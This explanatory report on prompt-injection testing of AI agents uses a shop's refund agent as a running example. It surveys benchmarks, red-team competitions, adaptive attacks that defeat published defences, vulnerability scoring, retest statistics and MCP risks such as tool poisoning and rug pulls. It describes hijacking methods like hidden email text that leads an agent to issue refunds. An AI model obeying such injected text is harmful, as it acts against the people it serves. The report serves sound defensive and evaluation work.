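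The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Testers need to read it alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also look safe because it cannot do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's check for this, in which the tester gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request to see whether it can do it.

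In the first experiments, the most effective version of the planted message worked on GPT-4o in 47.7% of tests. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, where outsiders controlled much of what the agent read, but never succeeded at one travel task that required two unrelated harmful steps.

Debenedetti and colleagues then tried four defences. The most effective was a tool filter, which makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. It lowered the attack's success rate to 7.5%, which is good evidence that the filter helps on these tasks and against this attack. It works because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. In 17% of the tests, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The shop's agent is in the same position because it needs the refund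 tool to handle complaints, so the 7.5% figure is a poor guide to the shop's risk.

### Fixed attacks and new ones

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test how much a test result depends on the attacks used. It chose an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks well. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of tests. Staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to write new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of tests.

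CAISI's team developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside, so the increase doesn't come from tailoring an attack to one task. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model and the defences stayed the same throughout, so a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks overstates its strength because the set consists of attacks that worked against earlier systems. Developers can train a model on those attacks or adjust a filter until it blocks them, but the test does not measure how hard it would be to find a new one.

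Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who changed their approach to suit each defence. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Three kinds of automated attack generated candidate texts, scored the model's responses, and kept and revised the most promising texts. More than 500 people also wrote attacks in an online competition. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

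Two of the defences work through the prompt. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but an automated search for better attacks raised it above 95% for both. Against a third defence, a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. Separate detection models did little better. Attacks found by the search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71%.

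Nasr and colleagues warn that these percentages are not comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using its original procedure and the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Their attackers also had large amounts of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence scores. A dishonest customer of the shop would have neither, so the experiment shows that each defence can fail, but not that such a customer could make it fail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

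The results are a strong reason not to rely on a filter alone. They are not evidence against the shop's 200-euro limit or designs such as CaMeL, because none of the 12 defences uses ordinary code to limit what an agent may do.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes worth $171,800. An attack succeeded if the agent broke its own written policy, for instance by showing one patient another's medical records. An AI judge scored the attempts, and government experts could review appeals.

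All 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organisers targeted. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall rate, 12.7%, because it counts successes per user session instead of per attempt. On that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that focused on indirect injection. The agent still had to take the harmful action, but most attacks now counted as successful only if its final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus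 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second condition matters when the user is the victim. In the shop, the user is the attacker, so the agent's reply doesn't need to hide the refund. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply. The 16% figure would be more relevant for an agent like the shop's.

Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate also looks less reassuring when results are counted by scenario, since participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed and that the models differed sharply. The differences are useful to a company choosing a model, because all 13 models faced the same kind of attackers under nearly the same rules.

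Gray Swan also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against the weaker Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent only with attacks collected from weak models could therefore greatly overestimate the agent's security.

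The number of successful attacks can also exaggerate how many different weaknesses people found. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack repeated.

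These rates come from participants who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that a stranger emailing the shop would lack. Competitions also cannot show how often anyone will attack a real agent, so the shop cannot predict its losses from these rates alone. If its agent still failed on 0.5% of hostile emails, it would pay about one fraudulent refund every ten months if it received 20 such emails a month, but about ten a month if it received 2,000.

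### One attempt or many

Testing an attack only once understates what a persistent attacker can do, even one who just repeats the same text. For five attacker goals from CAISI's AgentDojo tests, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Success rates varied widely between the goals. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and very damaging. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files would also be serious, but it rarely worked.

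The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per target behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, each using a different text, most models failed on nearly all of them.

The results for Opus 4.5 show how much such choices matter. Attacks on the model succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, where the count included every failed idea. The rate rose to 2.5% when Gray Swan reran only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, where the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

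Figures for many attempts are the most relevant to the shop. But repeated attempts also give the shop more chances to notice an attack, and most of these tests don't account for detection.

### Developers' figures from 2026

By 2026, the older benchmarks were too easy for the best models. Anthropic stopped reporting ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its July 2026 system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5 used a newer set from Gray Swan, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan's participants wrote the attacks against various models, and the attacks transferred well between them.

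Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. The table gives results for Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on. "Probes" are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark | Fixed set of attacks written by people | 1 | None | 0.2% |
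| IPI benchmark | The same set | 15 | None | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, trained on earlier models | 200 per scenario | None | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | The same | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, in 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade, trained on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | None | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
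| Computer use, 14 scenarios | The same | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 scenario |

The two coding rows use the same attacker and scenarios, so comparing them gives reasonable evidence that the probes help. The coding and computer-use rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the attacker's preparation differ.

The computer-use average is also misleading. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario. If the shop's refund task resembled it, the average would greatly understate the shop's risk.

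In the coding test, Anthropic trained Shade on earlier models before using it on Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed on 7.03% of attempts in the same test. If Shade was trained on Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's improvement may only reflect that Shade was better adapted to attacking the older model. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario or make hundreds of attempts without risking detection.

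No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test when the company's strongest safeguards were on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, this result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the company's own automated attacker and likewise states that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. The company trains GPT-Red against defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that, on a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on. People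 succeeded in only a small share of those scenarios. People still outperformed automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study nine months earlier, so their advantage may be disappearing.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Anthropic tested the same model on the IPI benchmark and found that attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI tested direct injections from an attacker whose texts it also uses to train its models, while Anthropic tested indirect injections that people wrote. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Each company has a commercial interest in the test it chose, and neither figure should be compared with the other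 company's results from a different test.

### Longer conversations and harmless instructions

Most of these tests give the attacker one message, but a customer can reply to the shop's agent and try again. Cisco compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models. It tested the models' refusals, not agents with tools, so its percentages do not apply directly to the shop. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% when attackers could adapt over several turns. Claude models did best against single messages, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did best in conversations, where about 8% of attacks succeeded.

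Just turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88% to below 48%. Even switching to a faster mode could therefore invalidate the shop's earlier test results.

Newer benchmarks are also designed to give agents more realistic work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor says it achieves the highest attack success rates against leading models from every provider. The company sells security services and presents high success rates as an advantage of its benchmark. Even if its numbers are right, they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens.

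Gray Swan keeps its tests current by running new rounds. It held the IPI competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. New rounds make it harder for developers to prepare for a known set of attacks, but they also mean that rates from different rounds are not directly comparable.

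*StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo alongside AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in settings such as shopping. Some of the outside content in AgentDyn contains helpful instructions, which makes it closer to the shop's situation. An honest customer might write, "Please reply to my work address, because I can't read this one until Monday." A defence that ignored every instruction in an email would do very well on a test where all such instructions were hostile, but it would also ignore reasonable requests from the shop's customers.

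## How red-team findings are turned into controls and evidence

A successful attack on a test copy of an agent shows one way the agent can fail. The company still has to work out why the attack worked, fix the agent, check the fix and keep a record that an auditor can use.

Suppose a tester sends a copy of the shop's agent an email about order 1002, which was delivered last week. In hidden text, the tester claims that the parcel is lost and tells the agent to refund 190 euros, and the agent does so.

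### From one success to a cause

The tester first has to reproduce the result. An agent can respond differently to the same email, so an attack that succeeds once could work rarely or half the time. The tester saves a full record of the run, including the model version, the instructions, the customer's notes and the log of tool calls, and then repeats the run 100 times. Before each run, the tester restores the notes file, because a false note left over from one run could make the next attack easier. If the agent pays in 12 of the 100 runs, the shop has a rate to compare with later results. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists record keeping, reporting and improvement planning as separate steps.

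To find the cause, the tester changes one thing at a time. If the agent still pays when the hidden text is removed, the problem is that it accepts customers' claims too readily, not prompt injection. If it pays only when the hidden text is present, the injection is one cause, and the other is that the MCP server accepted a refund for a parcel the courier had recorded as delivered.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four areas: the model, its implementation in an application, the infrastructure, and behaviour while the system runs. This finding belongs to at least two of them, because the model followed a stranger's text and the developers gave the server no rule to stop the payment. Reporting only "prompt injection" would direct the shop to the model's behaviour, which is the cause it is least able to remove.

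The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) wrote its Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide with the OWASP AI Exchange. The guide covers 12 categories of threat, such as permission escalation and memory poisoning, and includes test requirements and report templates. The tester could use the categories to look for related weaknesses, for example by checking whether the same email can also plant a false note.

### Scoring the finding with AIVSS

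Companies score findings to decide which to fix first. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS severity score and adds points for the agent's capabilities. The current version is 0.8, which came out in March 2026 as a joint publication with AIUC-1, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

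AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

For B, the attack is simple, works over the internet and needs no action from employees. It causes a limited loss of integrity (a false payment) but no leak or outage. If refunds go only to the card that paid, the attacker must be a customer, which an assessor could treat as low privilege. A flaw with these values scores 5.3 (Medium).

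The next step is to apply OWASP's rubric for the ten factors to the shop's agent.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It pays small refunds in the live shop without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and write, but only through five fixed tools |
| Language | 1.0 | The wording of an email can lead directly to a tool call |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses emails, orders and notes, but nothing wider |
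| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same email gives different results, and only the instructions require a genuine complaint |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its tool calls but not why the model made them |
| Persistence | 1.0 | Its notes last from one conversation to the next |
| Identity | 0.0 | It uses fixed service accounts |
| Multi-agent | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It cannot change its instructions or tools |

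F is therefore 5.5. T is 0.97 because the tester has a working attack, and M is 1 because the 200-euro limit does not block a 190-euro refund. The score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 7.8, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

Another assessor could reasonably get a different score. If the attacker doesn't need to be a customer, the CVSS score rises to 6.9 and the AIVSS score to 8.6. The rubric gives an agent full marks for self-modification only if it can alter tools, control flow or code, yet one of OWASP's worked examples gives full marks to an agent whose stored data an attacker has poisoned. An assessor who followed that example would count the shop's notes and get 8.3. All three AIVSS scores are in the High band, and OWASP advises users to compare bands rather than decimals. But an assessor who counted the 200-euro limit as a partial safeguard would get 6.5, which is Medium, so the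 choice of M matters more here than any of the ten factors.

The formula also pushes most findings towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples as Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and the other three as High. This makes the severity bands less useful for deciding what to fix first. OWASP says the method can reorder findings, which is true when the factors differ between them. But findings stay in their CVSS order if an assessor scores the ten factors once for the whole agent and uses the same T and M throughout.

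OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning the gap between 5 and 6 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10, and that averaging them is meaningless. Yet the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. The formula gives assessors a consistent way to record their judgement, but a score of 7.8 does not estimate how likely the shop is to lose money or how much it would lose.

### Choosing a fix and testing it

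The shop could switch to a model that resists injection better or reword the instructions. That might cut the 12% rate, but the next model version could raise it again. The shop could also redesign the system so that a quarantined model reads the email and ordinary code decides on the refund. Or it could restrict permissions by having the server reject refunds for delivered parcels and cap each customer's monthly refunds.

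OWASP recommends restricting the agent when its capabilities add far more to the score than the flaw itself does. In one of its examples, slow manipulation of an online assistant's goals scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. In the shop's case, the flaw adds more to the score than the capabilities do, but the server rule is still the quickest reliable fix. The rule would burden honest customers whose parcels were stolen from the doorstep after delivery, because an employee would have to handle their claims.

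The tester can check the server rule without the model by sending the server a refund request for a delivered order. Because the rule is ordinary code, one rejection and a few edge cases, such as an order with no delivery status or two simultaneous requests, are better evidence than hundreds of emails. The tester then resends the original email 100 times, along with some honest complaints to check that the agent still refunds those.

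The model may still request the refund in 12 of 100 runs, even though the server rejects all 12 requests. The shop should record both the number of requests and the number of rejections. The requests show that injection still works on the model, which would matter again if somebody removed the server rule.

AIVSS is a poor measure of whether a finding is closed. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, so the refund finding would fall only from 7.8 to 5.2 even if the server rule blocked the attack completely. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional, chosen because no safeguard can remove all the risk that comes with an agent. The shop should therefore use the retest to decide whether to close the finding.

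### Keeping the attack as a regression test

OWASP's 2025 guide includes a debriefing and an analysis after the tests, according to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*. OWASP's newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which opened for public comment in July 2026, has more concrete final steps. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases from planning to remediation. In the last phase, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and adds the attack to the automated regression tests. When developers change the software, these tests check that old faults have not come back.

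For the shop, the detection rule could raise an alarm whenever the agent requests a refund for a delivered parcel. The manual's metrics include recall (the share of attacks a detector catches), the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags), and pass@k (in an attack test, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds).

The automated tests need to run against the shop's real server code. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* covers PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft tool that can run attacks automatically before each release. The Alliance cautions that any permissions in PyRIT's tests are simulated and that no real system enforces them. The shop could therefore pass a test in which a simulated server refuses a refund, even though its real server would still pay it.

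OWASP also favours repeated tests in its agentic red-teaming taxonomy, part of a guide to security products for the second quarter of 2026. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* describes the taxonomy as a way to find, measure and reduce risks through attack tests and continuous feedback. NHI Mgmt Group's *The OWASP AI red teaming landscape and the new security stack*, which draws on a vendor's blog post, reports that the guide spreads testing across planning, data adaptation, development, operation and governance. The shop could use these stages to assign the work: developers would rerun the server test with every code change, and the people who operate the agent would rerun the email tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

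The last step is to record the remaining risk. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* includes this in its testing process, along with a remediation plan and a retest. The shop might record that a customer can still get up to 200 euros a month by lying about a parcel the courier has not yet marked as delivered, that the head of customer service accepted this risk on a certain date, and that she will review it in six months or after any change to the refund tool.

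### How much a clean retest shows

Suppose the shop changes the model instead of the server, sends the new version 300 hostile emails, and sees no refunds. If each email had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%. If p were higher, 300 failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on p. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

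The table shows what this bound, and those for other test sizes, would mean if an attacker made 100 independent attempts.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The shop would need nearly 6,000 attempts with no refund to be reasonably confident that 100 more would have at most a 5% chance of producing one. It needs far fewer to show that a change had some effect, because if the original email still worked 12% of the time, it would fail 25 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

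These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the 300 emails were ten wordings sent 30 times each, and each wording tends to work every time or fail every time, the shop has tested only about ten attacks. Ten failed attacks give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate.

The same average rate can also describe very different risks. If 1% of all possible wordings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings has a 63% chance, and can reuse one that works until the shop notices.

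Adaptive attackers do better still because they learn from each attempt. If the agent replies that it can refund only lost parcels, the attacker can claim in the next email that a parcel was lost. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, so no single p describes it. A fixed set of test emails cannot adapt in this way, which is why CAISI's new attacks did so much better than the existing ones.

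More emails from the same collection would not solve this problem. The shop could give a skilled tester a fixed budget, such as three days or 5,000 attempts, and have the tester report how many attempts the first refund took. It should also withhold some test emails from the developers so they cannot tune the agent to them.

### Where formal frameworks accept the result

SP 800-53 has controls for each stage of this work. CA-8 covers penetration testing, in which authorised attacks look for exploitable weaknesses. CA-2 covers assessments of whether controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect. CA-5 requires a plan of action that lists known weaknesses and how the organisation will correct them. RA-5 requires the organisation to monitor and scan for vulnerabilities and fix genuine ones within response times it sets.

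The table shows what the shop could submit under these controls and three other sets of requirements.

| Requirement | What the shop could submit | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| CA-8 | The report on the hostile email | No, the test only has to take place |
| CA-2 | The retest of the server rule | The assessor judges whether the control works, with no set attack rate |
| CA-5 | An entry with the fix, its owner and the due date | No |
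| RA-5 | Results of the regression tests | The organisation sets deadlines for repairs but no attack rate |
| AIUC-1's quarterly tests | The outside tester's results and the retest | The published requirements give no maximum attack success rate |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.4 | The test plan and its results | The company writes its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems only) | Test results against the provider's metrics | Yes, but the provider sets it in advance |

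None of these sets a numerical limit that applies to every agent. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. A universal limit would be hard to write because "below 1%" could refer to one attempt with an old attack or 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts, and an agent could pass the first test and fail the second. A useful threshold also has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and number of attempts.

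An organisation can also comply with SP 800-53 without anyone attacking its agent. CA-2, CA-5 and RA-5 are in all three baselines, but CA-8 is only in the high one, and the example agent would probably count as moderate. Red-team exercises are an enhancement, CA-8(2), in no baseline. RA-5 might not make up for the missing attack tests, because ordinary scanners look for known flaws in software and settings, and a weakness in one shop's refund rules will not be in their catalogues. NIST's draft advice to scan after significant model changes would help most if an agent overlay specified that the scan should include attacks like the hostile email.

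Without that advice, CA-2 is the best route for the refund finding. The shop would write down the server rule as a control, and the assessor would test whether it blocks refunds for delivered parcels. The result is evidence about a named control, which an auditor can use more easily than a general attack success rate. If the repair takes a month, the CA-5 entry shows that the shop knows about the weakness in the meantime. The shop should label the entry's score "AIVSS 7.8", since OWASP warns that these scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores, and an auditor might otherwise apply a repair deadline meant for CVSS.

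OWASP published a crosswalk to AIUC-1 alongside version 0.8 of AIVSS, so a tester can look up which requirements relate to the type of risk. The retailer relying on the shop's certificate should still ask what the quarterly testers counted as a failure and whether they retested the fix.

### Who tests and who reads the report

The shop's own staff know the system best and can test every release, but they may be reluctant to report a fault that delays a launch. An outside tester has less reason to protect the product but wants to keep the client. A tester that also sells security software has the opposite incentive, because alarming findings could help sell its product. SP 800-53 requires independent assessors in CA-2(1) and independent penetration testers in CA-8(1), which addresses part of the problem, but an outside firm that is independent of the people who build and run the agent still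 faces commercial pressure.

OWASP's vendor evaluation criteria, from early 2026, help buyers judge testers by listing good and bad signs, and cover realistic threat models, the rigour of the evaluation and governance. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* explains that many buyers can't tell whether a vendor tests how a system behaves or just runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Such a package might test whether the shop's agent can be made to write something offensive but never try the refund tool. Before signing a contract, the shop could ask for a sample report and check that it includes tool calls, the number of attempts and enough detail to repeat the attack.

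Even an honest and skilled tester finds only what the assignment allows. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares this to a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help test the building's security but don't help fool its employees, so a team with the wrong tools could leave the bank with a false sense of security. The shop would have the same problem if it gave testers access to the model but not to the MCP server. The scope should therefore appear next to the results in anything a customer reads.

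Deciding how much of the report to share is harder. Retailers that use the agent have a good claim to see it because they pay for the refunds. But a full report contains working attacks, some of which would probably work on other companies' agents too. Companies that expect to publish everything may also order easier tests. A reasonable compromise is to give retailers the date, the agent's version, the scope, the number of attempts and successes for each attacker goal, the repairs, the retest results and the remaining risk. The attack texts can stay with the shop, the tester and an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If the attacks worked partly because of the model, the shop should also send the texts to the model's developer.

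RA-5(11) in SP 800-53 is in all three baselines and requires a public channel where anyone can report a vulnerability. It does not require the organisation to publish what its own testers found.

A report also goes out of date when the agent changes. AIUC and OWASP both call for a new assessment when a company adds a model or tool, and OWASP's AIVSS guidance also calls for one when new attacks are observed. If the shop tested only quarterly, a new model installed the day after a test could handle refunds for almost three months before anyone tested it with attacks. The shop can avoid this by keeping the model version fixed in its settings, running the regression emails on a new version before switching, and paying for a new adaptive test when the change is large. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the shop doesn't know when its evidence stops applying, and it should tell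 its retailers so.

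## Security of tool protocols in the specification and in deployed servers

Red-team results usually describe a test copy of one agent, but researchers studying tool protocols can download the code of thousands of public MCP servers, or connect to servers in use, and count how many have a given weakness.

### One exchange under MCP

MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model. In the shop, the host is the scaffolding. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to the server. The server offers tools and runs them.

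An exchange in the shop has five steps:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and the format of the arguments (the values the tool needs).
2. The scaffolding puts the descriptions into the prompt, along with the shop's instructions and the customer's email.
3. The model writes a request for a tool, and the client sends it to the server.
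4. The server runs its own code with its own credentials and returns the result.
5. The scaffolding adds the result to the prompt, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next.

Without some technical fields, the request in step 3 might look like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "1002", "amount": 190 }
  }
}
```

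The server cannot determine from this message whether the shop's instructions or an attacker's hidden text led the model to write it. The server's own text also enters the prompt in steps 2 and 5. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP* that MCP standardises the format of a call but does not enforce limits on privileges or check that a tool does what its description says.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes between local and remote servers. A local server is usually a package from a public registry such as npm or PyPI. The host runs it on the user's computer with that user's permissions. A remote server is a web service that anyone on the internet can use unless the operator restricts access.

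A2A connects an agent to another agent instead of to a tool. The receiving agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and the login it requires. The first agent sends a task, and the receiving agent works out how to do it and returns the result, sometimes much later. An MCP server need not contain a model, but if the shop used A2A to ask a courier's agent about a parcel, a model at the courier would probably read the request. An injected instruction could then pass from one company's agent to the other's, much as one passed between agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment.

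### What the specification requires

The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that support it should use OAuth 2.1, and local servers should take their credentials from the environment they run in.

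A remote server that requires authorisation rejects a request without a token and tells the client how to find the login server. The user logs in through a browser and approves access, and the login server issues a token. The client must state which MCP server it wants the token for. That server must check that the token is meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. The shop's refund server would therefore reject a token meant for a courier's MCP server. This protection depends on the login server supporting it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

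According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision also requires clients to check which login server sent a reply, if the reply names one. This makes it harder for a hostile login server to obtain another server's code.

Users give consent when they approve access in the browser. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that MCP also calls for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. Neither form of consent would help the shop much with refunds, because its agent works unattended on the shop's behalf and customers never approve its access.

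Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's analysis, finds that agent identity, authorisation of each request, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. NIST's identity tenets address much of this, but they are voluntary. The white-text email would still work, because the shop's genuine agent would present a valid token.

The revision also removed MCP's opening handshake and session numbers, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the shop's server used "notes-57" as the handle for a customer's notes, hidden text could ask the model to send "notes-58" instead. Developers would have to make the server check that the handle belongs to the customer who wrote. This fits SecurityWeek's assessment in *New Enterprise-Ready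 MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* that the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

Older advice therefore needs revision. In *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, imolloy asks the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to review its MCP white paper, including any guidance on setting up sessions.

### OWASP's ten MCP risks

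OWASP's separate Top 10 for MCP is still in beta. The table takes the names of the risk areas from a vendor's summary, LatticeFlow's *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, and applies each one to the shop.

| Code | Risk area | In the shop | Could software without a model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP01 | Token mismanagement | The payment key appears in a log | Yes |
| MCP02 | Scope creep | The agent's account gains a right to change prices, and nobody removes it | Yes |
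| MCP03 | Tool poisoning | An outside tool's description tells the model to send it order records | No |
| MCP04 | Supply chain attacks | An update to the server's email library contains malicious code | Yes |
| MCP05 | Command injection | The server puts an attachment's file name into a system command | Yes |
| MCP06 | Intent subversion | Hidden text turns a complaint into a refund | No |
| MCP07 | Authentication failures | The server answers any program that connects | Yes |
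| MCP08 | Audit gaps | The log does not show which email led to a refund | Yes |
| MCP09 | Shadow deployments | An employee runs an MCP server that the security team doesn't know about | Yes |
| MCP10 | Context over-sharing | One customer's notes enter another customer's prompt | Partly: any software can mix up records, but a model may also repeat them in a reply |

Seven of the ten risks are familiar from other software, and general catalogues such as SP 800-53 already have controls for them. Tool poisoning and intent subversion exist only because a model may treat what it reads as an instruction.

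Padilla uses the same ten codes for a different list, where MCP01 is tool poisoning, so a code is ambiguous unless the list is named.

### Hostile descriptions and tools that change

Suppose the shop connects a courier's MCP server to track parcels, and the tracking tool's description contains an instruction to include the customer's last ten orders in every request. The scaffolding puts that description into the prompt for every email, so the model receives the instruction even when a customer asks about something else.

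A server can also offer harmless tools until the shop approves it and then change them, which security researchers call a "rug pull". OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (February 2026) is the main community guide for developers. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, it recommends cryptographic signing against both rug pulls and tool poisoning. A signature can show who wrote a tool's description and whether anyone has altered it since, but a courier could also sign a hostile description that it wrote itself.

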